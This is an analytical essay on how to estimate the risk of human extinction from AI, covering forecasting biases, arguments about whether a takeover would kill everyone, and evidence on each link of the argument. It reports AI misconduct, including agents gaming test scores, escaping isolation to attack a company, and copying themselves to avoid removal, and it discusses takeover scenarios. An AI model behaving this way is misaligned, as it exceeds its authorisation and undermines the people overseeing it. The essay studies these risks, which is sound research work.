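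When Redelmeier and colleagues divided a question into two parts, the distortion disappeared. Medical students gave the heart patient a 78% chance of surviving his hospital stay if asked about survival and a 21% chance of dying if asked about death, for a total of 99%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that the probabilities people gave to an event and its opposite sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less.

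### Missing branches

If naming a route makes it look more probable, omitting it should make it look less probable. The best-known test of this used a fault tree for a car that won't start. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) examined whether people notice when large parts of the diagram are missing.

The full tree had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". In the main experiment, 93 college students saw the full tree and estimated what share of starting failures each branch caused. Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions told everyone that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

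Someone who noticed that branches were missing would have moved their share to "all other problems". The table compares the share that "all other problems" received with the share it should have received, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" in the cut tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
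| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students in the first row moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they were shown. The battery's share rose from 26% to 43%, although nothing about batteries had changed.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues judged them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share, though they still overlooked more than half of what was missing from a diagram of their own trade. Only 16 mechanics saw the cut tree and 13 saw the full one, so the difference between them and the students may be partly chance.

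A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a cut tree judged starting failures as a whole to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This second finding matters more for extinction, because it suggests that an incomplete list of routes may lead people to underestimate the total as well as misjudge the shares. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. An analyst could therefore make "loss of control" look more important just by dividing it into five boxes and leaving "war" in one.

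The original experiment can't show whose estimates were right, because it compared people's judgements with other people's, not with records of breakdowns. Its main result has held up, however. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) starts from the same pattern and tests three explanations for it. People might not think of the missing causes, might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or might trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust is part of the reason, an official-looking fault tree of AI risks could mislead readers more than a rough sketch.

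### When splitting improves judgement

Splitting a question into parts can greatly reduce the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When another group first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. Asking for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, without the extra question, reduced it to 25%. Doing both reduced it to 11%.

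This suggests a better way to question experts about a route to extinction. An analyst could ask them to imagine 1,000 possible futures and estimate in how many an AI escapes control, then in how many of those it goes on to kill everyone, instead of asking for the probability that both happen. The answers can't violate the conjunction rule, because the second group of futures is part of the first.

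In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong studied when splitting makes estimates more accurate. People estimated quantities either directly or by multiplying several factors. Splitting helped when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but often made estimates worse in other cases.

Splitting seems to suit a probability of extinction, which is extreme and very uncertain, but it helps only if people know more about the factors than about the whole. That is more plausible for the early links than for the last one. Dividing the last link into five smaller guesses would make the multiple-stage fallacy more likely without adding any knowledge.

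### Which way the errors run, and how to check for them

The direction of the error depends on what the analyst splits and what they leave whole.

| What the analyst does | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Cuts one route into many links and ignores a shared cause that makes them rise and fall together | Too low |
| Gives moderate probabilities to links that are in fact very likely | Too low |
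| Gives moderate probabilities to links that are in fact very unlikely | Too high |
| Lists many things that must go right for humanity to survive and treats them as independent | Too high |
| Asks for a separate probability for each of many routes and adds them up | Too high |
| Leaves some routes out | Too low |
| Judges one detailed story as a whole | Too high |

Several of these can affect the same estimate, and nothing guarantees that they cancel out. The following checks catch most of them.

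**The analyst should describe the world at each link before estimating its probability.** At the fourth link, for example, the analyst should write down what must already have happened and what those events would imply about developers, governments and AI systems. Silver might have asked what kind of candidate wins New Hampshire and outlasts most of his rivals. If the probabilities hardly change from link to link, the analyst should be able to explain why the earlier events provide so little information about the later ones.

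**It helps to estimate the whole separately, preferably first.** Suppose that five links multiply to 3%, but the same person's direct estimate is 15%. The links average about 50%, and would have to average about 68% to reach 15%. The person can then consider which links should be higher. They may find that none should, and that the direct estimate included routes missing from the model or came from a vivid story. Averaging 3% and 15% would skip this check. Kokotajlo's own total was well above the product of his answers, so he had a similar gap to explain.

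**Forecasters should split the event and its opposite equally finely.** Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, and to unpack the alternatives to the diagnosis they have in mind. Similarly, someone who lists ten routes to extinction but only one outcome for survival should divide survival into cases such as a technical plateau, a ban, successful alignment and remote survivors. An organiser can also ask one group for the probability of extinction and another for the probability of survival. If the average answers total much more or less than 100%, the wording of the question is affecting the results.

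The tree should have an "other" branch for unlisted routes, with more than a token probability. The car experiment shows that adding the branch isn't enough, because people assign it very little probability. Asking people who haven't seen the tree to list every route they can think of gives a rough idea of how large that probability should be. If a fifth of their routes fit nowhere in the tree, an "other" branch of 1% is hard to defend, even though those routes don't necessarily carry a fifth of the probability. The estimate should be higher than this exercise suggests, because the lists will still miss routes that none of them thought of.

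## From loss of control to extinction: the last link

Carlsmith's six premises end in existential catastrophe, and many other analyses of AI takeover also stop short of extinction. To get a probability of extinction, an analyst has to add a last link, the probability that everyone dies if people permanently lose control. On Carlsmith's numbers, the probability of permanent disempowerment is 5.4%. A last link of 95% would make the probability of extinction 5.1%, and one of 25% would make it 1.4%.

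This link is easy to miss because writers often use one name for several outcomes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, counts three outcomes as a "takeover catastrophe": humanity loses control of its future, people lose the capacity to live flourishing lives, or they die out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) separates such outcomes. It calls an AI system "prepotent" if it would transform the world and people couldn't stop it, and "unsurvivable" if its use would create conditions in which the human species can't survive. Every unsurvivable system is prepotent, but people might survive a prepotent one.

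Whether they would survive depends on four questions:

1. Would a system in control want people dead?
2. If not, would they die as a side effect of what it does?
3. Could it finish the task, given unlimited time?
4. Could it run without people?

Extinction requires either a motive to kill or a lethal side effect. A system that set out to kill everyone would also have to reach the last survivors, and if it still needed human workers, killing them would destroy it too.

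### Indifference and sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known argument that everyone would die. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that superintelligent AI will very probably kill everyone if development continues on its current course.

Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to people could still kill them. More energy and materials would help it achieve its goals, and people live on a planet that has both. Space contains far more energy than the Earth does, but the AI could take the energy from both. If it captured all the Sun's light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it.

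Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what it would cost to let the Earth keep its share. The share is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

π × (6,400 km)² / (4π × (150 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay.

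People might not be able to trade for the sunlight they need, because a superintelligence might get more from using the sunlight itself than from anything people could make with it. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns cuts one country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the principle assumes that both partners go on existing. After cars arrived, many horses were no longer worth the cost of their hay, even though they could still pull loads.

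The argument depends on an AI that always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to build one because AI systems that work relentlessly solve harder problems and earn more money. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, restarted the program and made it print the answer. That is evidence of persistence at a set task, which is very different from wanting all of the Sun's energy. His point about competition is stronger. If a company built an AI that took a little power and then left everyone alone, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

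Soares also argues that an indifferent AI might want people dead because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might become a rival. A commenter replied that a superintelligence could assign several AI guards to each person using few resources compared with those needed to keep that person alive. This is a good answer for a system with total control, but a weaker system still fighting for control might not be able to spare the resources for guards.

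### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND also concerns the last link. The Observatory argued that an AI would not need to kill many people to take control, and could then take any length of time to kill everyone else.

Its historical example is the Dutch surrender in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam. The bombing killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.013%. The same share of the world's population today would be about 1.1 million people.

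The example shows that an attacker can take control of a country while killing very few of its people, but the ratio isn't a general rule. The ratio leaves out the Dutch soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing. The Soviet Union lost more than a tenth of its people in the same war and didn't surrender. Dutch commanders gave up partly to save lives, because Germany had threatened to bomb other cities. People who believed an AI meant to kill everyone would gain nothing by surrendering, so the AI would have to hide its intentions or make resistance impossible.

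The occupation that followed is more relevant to the last link. The Germans relied on Dutch officials to run the country, and Allied armies ended their rule after five years. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no outside armies, though it might need human officials just as much. Control made mass murder easier. With the help of Dutch population registers and police, the occupiers deported and killed about three-quarters of the country's Jews. They didn't try to exterminate the rest of the population, most of whom survived, so who died depended on the occupiers' aims as well as their control.

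Unlimited time would help an AI with the problem that Vermeer's team thought hardest, which was finding isolated survivors. It doesn't make extinction certain, however. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a formula for the chance that humanity is still alive at time t after a takeover:

M(t) = exp(−∫ m(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

Here m(s) is the extinction hazard at time s, the rate at which the risk builds up at that moment. If the hazard stays constant, extinction is eventually certain. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every 50 years, humanity has a 49% chance of surviving forever. The hazard might fall like this if the AI no longer treated people as a threat, or if it had already finished the construction that endangered them.

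### Could it run without people?

Vermeer counted the ability to operate without people among the capabilities an AI would need to wipe out humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes necessary tasks that only people can do as bottlenecks, since automating every other task doesn't remove the need for people. If making a computer chip takes 100 steps and machines can do 99 of them, a factory still can't make chips without people.

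A system could therefore take control long before it could do without human labour. While it still needed that labour, it would have a reason to keep its workers alive, along with the people who feed them, but they might be a small part of humanity. That reason would disappear once machines could do the remaining tasks, and a system in permanent control could wait until then.

### The price of sparing people

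Soares accepts that his argument covers only an AI with no concern for people at all. His critics mostly accept the argument for that case, but doubt that an AI would be so indifferent.

In reply to the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that killing people would gain an AI only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources, so even a very weak preference for human survival would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity would readily spend more than that on helping aliens or honouring gods that most people don't believe in. He thinks the main drawback of sparing people would be delay, since an AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to expand its industry more slowly. He guesses the delay would be about a month.

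During training, an AI might acquire some concern for people, because it learns from human writing and developers reward it for treating people well. Christiano also points out that humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know of, care slightly about weaker creatures. One example is weak evidence, but it makes it hard to be nearly certain that an AI wouldn't care even a millionth as much.

Trade or caution could also lead an AI to spare people. It might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for living humans, or suspect that it is in a simulation someone built to see how it treats them. These possibilities don't have to be likely, because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources. If the reward were a thousandth of those resources, a one in a million chance of receiving it would justify using a billionth of them. Soares thinks some of these arguments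 are confused, though he finds it plausible that an AI would kill people but store records of their brains to sell to aliens.

Christiano nevertheless thinks a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between powerful AI systems, in which taking even a few extra days to spare people could mean defeat. A weak AI might also kill many people to gain control, and some AIs might dislike people or want the whole Earth for a data centre. He considers each of these causes more likely than pure indifference.

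Ryan Greenblatt put rough numbers on the possibilities in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the blog of an AI safety organisation. Assuming that misaligned AI has taken over, he estimates the probability of extinction from three causes:

- The AI's industrial expansion kills everyone as a side effect: 15%
- The AI actively wants people dead, or changed so drastically that it amounts to death: 4%
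- The takeover itself kills everyone: 5%, provided industrial expansion doesn't

These add up to roughly 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Including the futures with survivors, he expects about half of the people now alive to die.

The largest figure depends on how likely the AI is to have some small motive for keeping people alive, which Greenblatt puts at 85%. He gives about a 15% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient, had to compete with other AIs, or never got round to acting on such a minor goal. That leaves a 72% chance that a motive exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.85).

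One reader accepted most of this reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10–15%. Using the midpoint, 12.5%, lowers the 72% to 11%. In Greenblatt's estimates, everyone dies in three-fifths of the cases where industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity. If that proportion held in the remaining 89% of cases, the probability of extinction from expansion alone would be about 53%. Replacing 85% with 12.5% would therefore more than triple the 15%, and neither input comes from a measurement.

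Greenblatt's definition of extinction also affects his total. He counts only deaths within 300 years of the takeover, and he doesn't count people as dead if they willingly become digital copies. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, humanity would be extinct in a world of digital copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's supplement, that slight concern would help only if it were exactly the right kind. An AI might alter the people it preserved, much as humans might remove parasites from nature if they could. It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity, or care about all animals equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. At least four of their seven examples leave people alive, though often in terrible conditions, so the reply is a better argument for catastrophe than for extinction. In a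 discussion with Christiano, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI might keep people alive and alter them.

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes thought mass killing was unlikely to leave a large part of humanity alive. The reader argued that if industry began to make the Earth uninhabitable, people would fight back, which would give an otherwise indifferent AI a reason to exterminate them. This is plausible if people could still do damage, but otherwise their resistance would give the AI little reason to kill them.

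Greenblatt doubts that whether an AI takeover would lead to extinction should change what anyone does, because a takeover would be a disaster even if everyone survived. A commenter on Soares's essay disagreed, arguing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. People who warn the public of certain death therefore need good evidence that a takeover would kill everyone, even if a lower probability would justify the same precautions.

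### Slow routes

People could also lose control without a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary incentives could erode human influence over society's main systems, even without hostile AI or any single leap in what AI can do. They conclude that this could lead to an existential catastrophe, but losing influence doesn't by itself kill anyone.

Extinction would require a further step after loss of control. For example, machines might outbid people for land and energy, while governments that no longer needed human workers or taxpayers stopped protecting people. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended omnicide, this step happens when infrastructure for machines replaces farming.

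Christiano's argument that sparing people would take few resources is weaker on this route, because it assumes that some AI can decide to give those resources up. If thousands of AI-run companies compete, each may lose business by leaving land to people, even if sparing them would take very little of the whole economy's resources. Greenblatt's 25% doesn't settle the matter, since he excludes cases in which AIs gain power through deals with people and mostly keep their side.

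People might also die out without first losing the ability to save themselves. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* describes a path on which humanity could at every point prevent its extinction but never does.

Kasirzadeh separates decisive events from accumulating disruptions, and mentions extinction only in her definition of the decisive kind. In the accumulative kind, disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her example, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could survive any one of these, but together they make society fragile.

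An accumulative collapse would probably leave survivors in isolated places, even with the AI-designed pathogens in the scenario. An AI could pursue them only if it kept running, and it would stop if the collapse cut off its electricity. So this kind of collapse seems less likely to end in extinction than a takeover by an AI that can maintain itself.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption matters more for Kulveit and colleagues' route to extinction, because a machine economy can crowd people out only if it keeps growing. It would also have to be able to run without people before it took away what they need to live.

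### Which of the four questions evidence can reach

Whether AI could run without people is the question researchers can study most directly. Engineers can list the jobs in mines, chip factories and power stations that no machine can do, and track how the list changes. A long list would be good evidence that an AI in control would need people for now, though not that it always would.

Physicists can answer part of the question about side effects by calculating how much sunlight the Earth needs and how much heat a given amount of industry would release. But an AI's preferences would determine whether it would accept a small loss to prevent the damage, and whether it would want people dead.

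Experiments on present systems offer some evidence about those preferences. For example, researchers could test whether an AI agent gives up a little of its reward to avoid harming someone who can neither help nor punish it. Christiano's case would lose more if agents never did this than it would gain if they usually did, because training rewards AI systems for seeming kind. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may not be 95% nice. Nobody has observed what an AI does once it no longer needs human approval, so the answers to both questions for such a system still rest mostly on argument.

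Judging whether an AI with unlimited time could cause human extinction depends almost entirely on argument. Part of the answer is true by definition, since disempowerment means that people have permanently lost control and can't take it back. But the AI's goals might change over thousands of years, or another AI might replace it, and no experiment could run long enough to test either possibility.

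## Finding the links that lack evidence

Some links on a route to extinction are supported by experiments, while others are supported only by an argument or a guess. Researchers have looked for the poorly supported links by reviewing the evidence for each claim, by asking forecasters which questions, if answered, would change their estimates most, and by comparing the reasoning of people who disagree. These methods can find different gaps, because a link that lacks evidence may not affect anyone's estimate, and comparing disagreements can miss a link that both sides agree on without evidence.

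### An evidence map from 2023

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Rose Hadshar graded the support for the argument that misaligned AI systems will seek power. She wrote the review for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. She drew on published work, a new database of examples, and interviews with six existential risk researchers, none of them a sceptic. For each claim, she separated observations of AI systems from conceptual arguments and proofs.

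The best-supported claim concerned specification gaming, in which a system does what its scoring rule rewards instead of what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. A healthcare algorithm used in 2019 predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because Black patients had less access to care, they cost less, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

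Most of the clear examples of AI systems gaming their objectives came from games and simulations, and none had caused a catastrophe. Hadshar was confident that future systems would do this to some extent, but not that they would do it severely enough to threaten humanity. One experiment found that more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes suddenly.

Hadshar found much weaker evidence for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits the intended one during training but not afterwards. In one demonstration, researchers trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Every example she found was a demonstration like this, with no harm in the real world. The researchers could see only what the agent did, so they couldn't tell which goal it had learned,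 or whether it had one.

Hadshar considered the conceptual arguments and mathematical proofs for power-seeking strong, though Thorstad has since disputed what such proofs establish. The observational evidence was weak. Agents had sought power in toy environments, and language models had produced text expressing a willingness to acquire resources, but they might have done so only because their training text contains similar statements. Hadshar knew of no real-world case of misaligned power-seeking, and she called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive".

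The review also shows which links nobody had examined in this way. Hadshar matched the claims she reviewed to Carlsmith's premises 3 and 4, on the difficulty of alignment and on harmful power-seeking. She left out the later premises, on permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe, so her review stops well before the steps in which people die or humanity goes extinct.

### What has changed since the review

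In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the attack. Its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the main motive was to find out how the test was scored.

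This strengthens the evidence for specification gaming, because the agents' pursuit of a score led to an attack on a real company. It also weakens Hadshar's statement that no real-world examples of power-seeking exist. Carlsmith counts access to computers and infrastructure as power, and the agents gained access that nobody had given them. But according to METR's explanation, they used it for one test, which is very different from trying to gain lasting control over people. The incident is less informative about goal misgeneralisation, since agents that pursue a score may have learned exactly what their training rewarded.

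Hadshar suggested that evidence may be weak either because the predicted behaviour will never appear or because it will appear only once systems become more capable and pursue goals more consistently. The attack supports the second explanation for at least some kinds of unauthorised action. It is therefore risky to be reassured by a lack of evidence for other links, unless that evidence should already have appeared.

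### Ranking questions by the value of their answers

An evidence map doesn't show which gaps are worth filling. Value of information measures how much someone expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of extinction at 10% and is considering two questions, each equally likely to be answered yes or no.

- **Question A:** yes would raise the estimate to 16%, and no would lower it to 4%.
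- **Question B:** yes would raise the estimate to 10.5%, and no would lower it to 9.5%.

In both cases the average of the two possible results is still 10%. It has to be, because an analyst who expected the answer to raise the estimate on average should raise it now. Question A is clearly more useful, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament of 2022, uses a formula to say how much more:

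VOI = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

Here U is extinction and c is the answer yes. D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would have the highest possible value, which is 0.325 on this scale for someone who starts with a 10% probability of extinction. The Institute reports each question's value as a percentage of this maximum.

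- Question A: 0.5 × 0.0172 + 0.5 × 0.0253 = 0.0213, or 6.5% of the maximum
- Question B: 0.5 × 0.000137 + 0.5 × 0.000141 = 0.000139, or 0.04% of the maximum

Question A would move the estimate 12 times as far, but it is worth about 150 times as much, because the value of a small movement grows roughly with the square of its size. The formula also depends on how likely each answer is. An event that would raise the estimate from 10% to 60%, but has only a 1% chance, is worth 2.4% of the maximum. That is much less than question A, even though the event would be far more alarming.

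A high value doesn't guarantee that the answer affects a decision, since a government might pay for the same precautions whether the estimate is 4% or 16%.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *Conditional Trees* to look for better questions about AI. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome, in this case extinction caused by AI by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would change their estimate a great deal if they happened by dates such as 2030 or 2050. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening.

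The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute estimating each one, then made more careful estimates for a short list. They also rated ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Of the 13 questions based on the interviews that were compared with these, nine scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance.

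These are some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum:

- By 2050, AI causes deaths on a large scale and governments respond ineffectually: 6.3%
- By 2030, AI systems keep many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting homes or jobs: 3.6%
- By 2050, developers have to disable an AI system because it has sought power: 1.6%
- An AI system passes a well-known version of the Turing test, a popular question on the websites: 0.3%

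The low score for the Turing test helps to show what forecasters had been neglecting. Nearly half of the questions from the websites were about how fast AI would progress, and only 7% were about actual harm, compared with 20% of those from the interviews. The websites' users mostly asked about the first links of the route, while the people with the most developed views wanted to know what would happen later.

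The rankings are shaky. With eight forecasters, one extreme answer can put a question at the top, and the leading question for 2030 ranked first partly because of one person's answer. For every question, at least one forecaster would learn little or nothing from the result. The quick first round also filtered questions poorly. As a check, the researchers kept two random low-scoring questions, and one of them came second among the 2030 questions when a separate group of experts rated them. Many of the discarded questions might also have done well.

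The experts and superforecasters sometimes disagreed even about whether a discovery should raise or lower their estimates. If researchers learned by 2030 that a pathogen capable of causing extinction was feasible, the superforecasters would nearly double their estimate of the risk of extinction by AI, whereas the experts would lower theirs by about a fifth.

McCaslin and colleagues also defined extinction as a fall in population below 5,000, which leaves out the end of the last link, the decline from there to zero. A question about the fate of the last isolated communities could therefore score low in this study and still be crucial to whether everyone dies.

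### Why informed people still disagree

A question whose answer changes one person's estimate won't necessarily bring two people's estimates closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (March 2024), describes a second Institute project that studied this. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, exchanged arguments online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

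The sceptics and the worried group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed this to governments and the public starting to take AI risk seriously, not to the sceptics' arguments.

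Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different views about whether powerful AI will arrive don't seem to explain it either. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and the others would be reassured if none did. For the typical pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between them by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

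The rest came mostly from expectations about the longer term. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main disagreements:

- how long it will take for AI to far surpass people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. They also assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species.

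The median worried participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. Dividing each group's final estimate of existential catastrophe by these figures shows roughly how likely each group thought it was that such mass killing would end in existential catastrophe. The result is 63% for the worried group and 12% for the sceptics. These figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions and a collapse might begin without mass killing. The groups differed by a factor of 32 about mass killing, but only by a factor of about five about what would follow it.

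Most of the disagreement therefore concerned the links before the last one, even though the last one has the least evidence. Settling the argument would mean studying how AI systems come to harm people on a huge scale, but a better estimate of the probability of extinction would also require studying survival. The two groups disagreed less about survival, but that might only mean that both were guessing.

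### Reconstructing people's reasoning

Getting experts to debate for two months is expensive, and few will agree to it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead had language models extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme that has had many AI researchers as guests. The models broke each argument into a chain of premises and labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value judgement. The first version of the paper, from 2025, had no separate category for forecasts. The models also added premises that an argument needed but the speaker hadn't stated.

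The researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. Where two conclusions conflicted, they used the models to look for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
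| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Facts about the present | 39% | 19% |
| Value judgements | 17% | 11% |

For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, with good AI systems countering bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that AI will start to modify itself, and that people will get no second chance after an existential failure. More facts about today's AI wouldn't show which of them is right unless those facts helped predict how failures would spread and whether people could recover.

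The study also suggests that the weak links are easy to miss because speakers often don't say them aloud. Across the whole podcast, speakers left unstated about a third of their causal premises, which are the claims that divide people most, compared with 9% of their factual ones.

Koçak and colleagues didn't judge whether anyone's premises were true, and podcast guests may argue differently in a technical paper. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers, but language models did nearly all of the work. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues used a completely different method and also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models more than to moral values. Neither method can reveal an error that both sides make, because both methods compare people who disagree.

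### The evidence on six links

METR's investigation covers the first of six links that appear on many of the routes to extinction. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover three of the others.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuasion is one of the four capabilities on Vermeer's list.

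In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether AI systems could copy themselves without permission. It divided this into getting money and computing capacity, obtaining the model's own files, installing them elsewhere, and keeping the copy running. With ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 task groups. The models still struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last, and the Institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat. Newer systems have since overtaken all five models.

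*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI systems and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the whole series of laboratory tasks, a difference small enough to be chance. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. So few people in either group completed the series that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI.

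The last two links have no comparable experiments. Nobody has shown an AI system keeping its own power supply, computers and factories running without people, which is another of Vermeer's four capabilities. Some sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues expected that a "long tail" of tasks would continue to require humans, but they had not tested this. For isolated survivors, the main evidence is still the arithmetic and judgement of Vermeer's team.

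| Link | Best current evidence | What is missing | Does it carry over to an extinction route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts outside its authorised scope | METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face | Cases in which agents keep going for weeks while people try to stop them | Partly. Restrictions failed and many agents cooperated, but the apparent motive was to understand a test, not to harm people. |
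| AI persuades people to help it | Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with debaters and canvassers | Tests of requests that are costly, secret or against the listener's interests | Partly. It applies best to helpers who don't know the purpose. Donors risk only their money. |
| AI copies itself and resists removal | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of separate steps | The whole sequence, against defenders who are looking for the copies | Yes for escaping control, but not for killing anyone. The copies would still depend on computers that people maintain. |
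| AI helps novices in the laboratory | Hong and colleagues' randomised trial | A trial with current models, and one with more experienced participants | Only to the start of a misuse route. Neither success nor failure in a laboratory shows whether isolated people would survive. |
| AI operates without human maintainers | The present dependence of power stations and data centres on their staff | A long trial in which machines run and repair a site without help | Yes for today's systems, which would fail along with their operators. It is weak evidence about future ones. |
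| An attack reaches isolated survivors | Vermeer's team's calculations | Estimates of how many communities could live without outside supplies, and for how long | Yes, since this is the last link. But past disasters didn't search for survivors, so history may make survival look too easy. |

### Why evidence on one link may not fit the next

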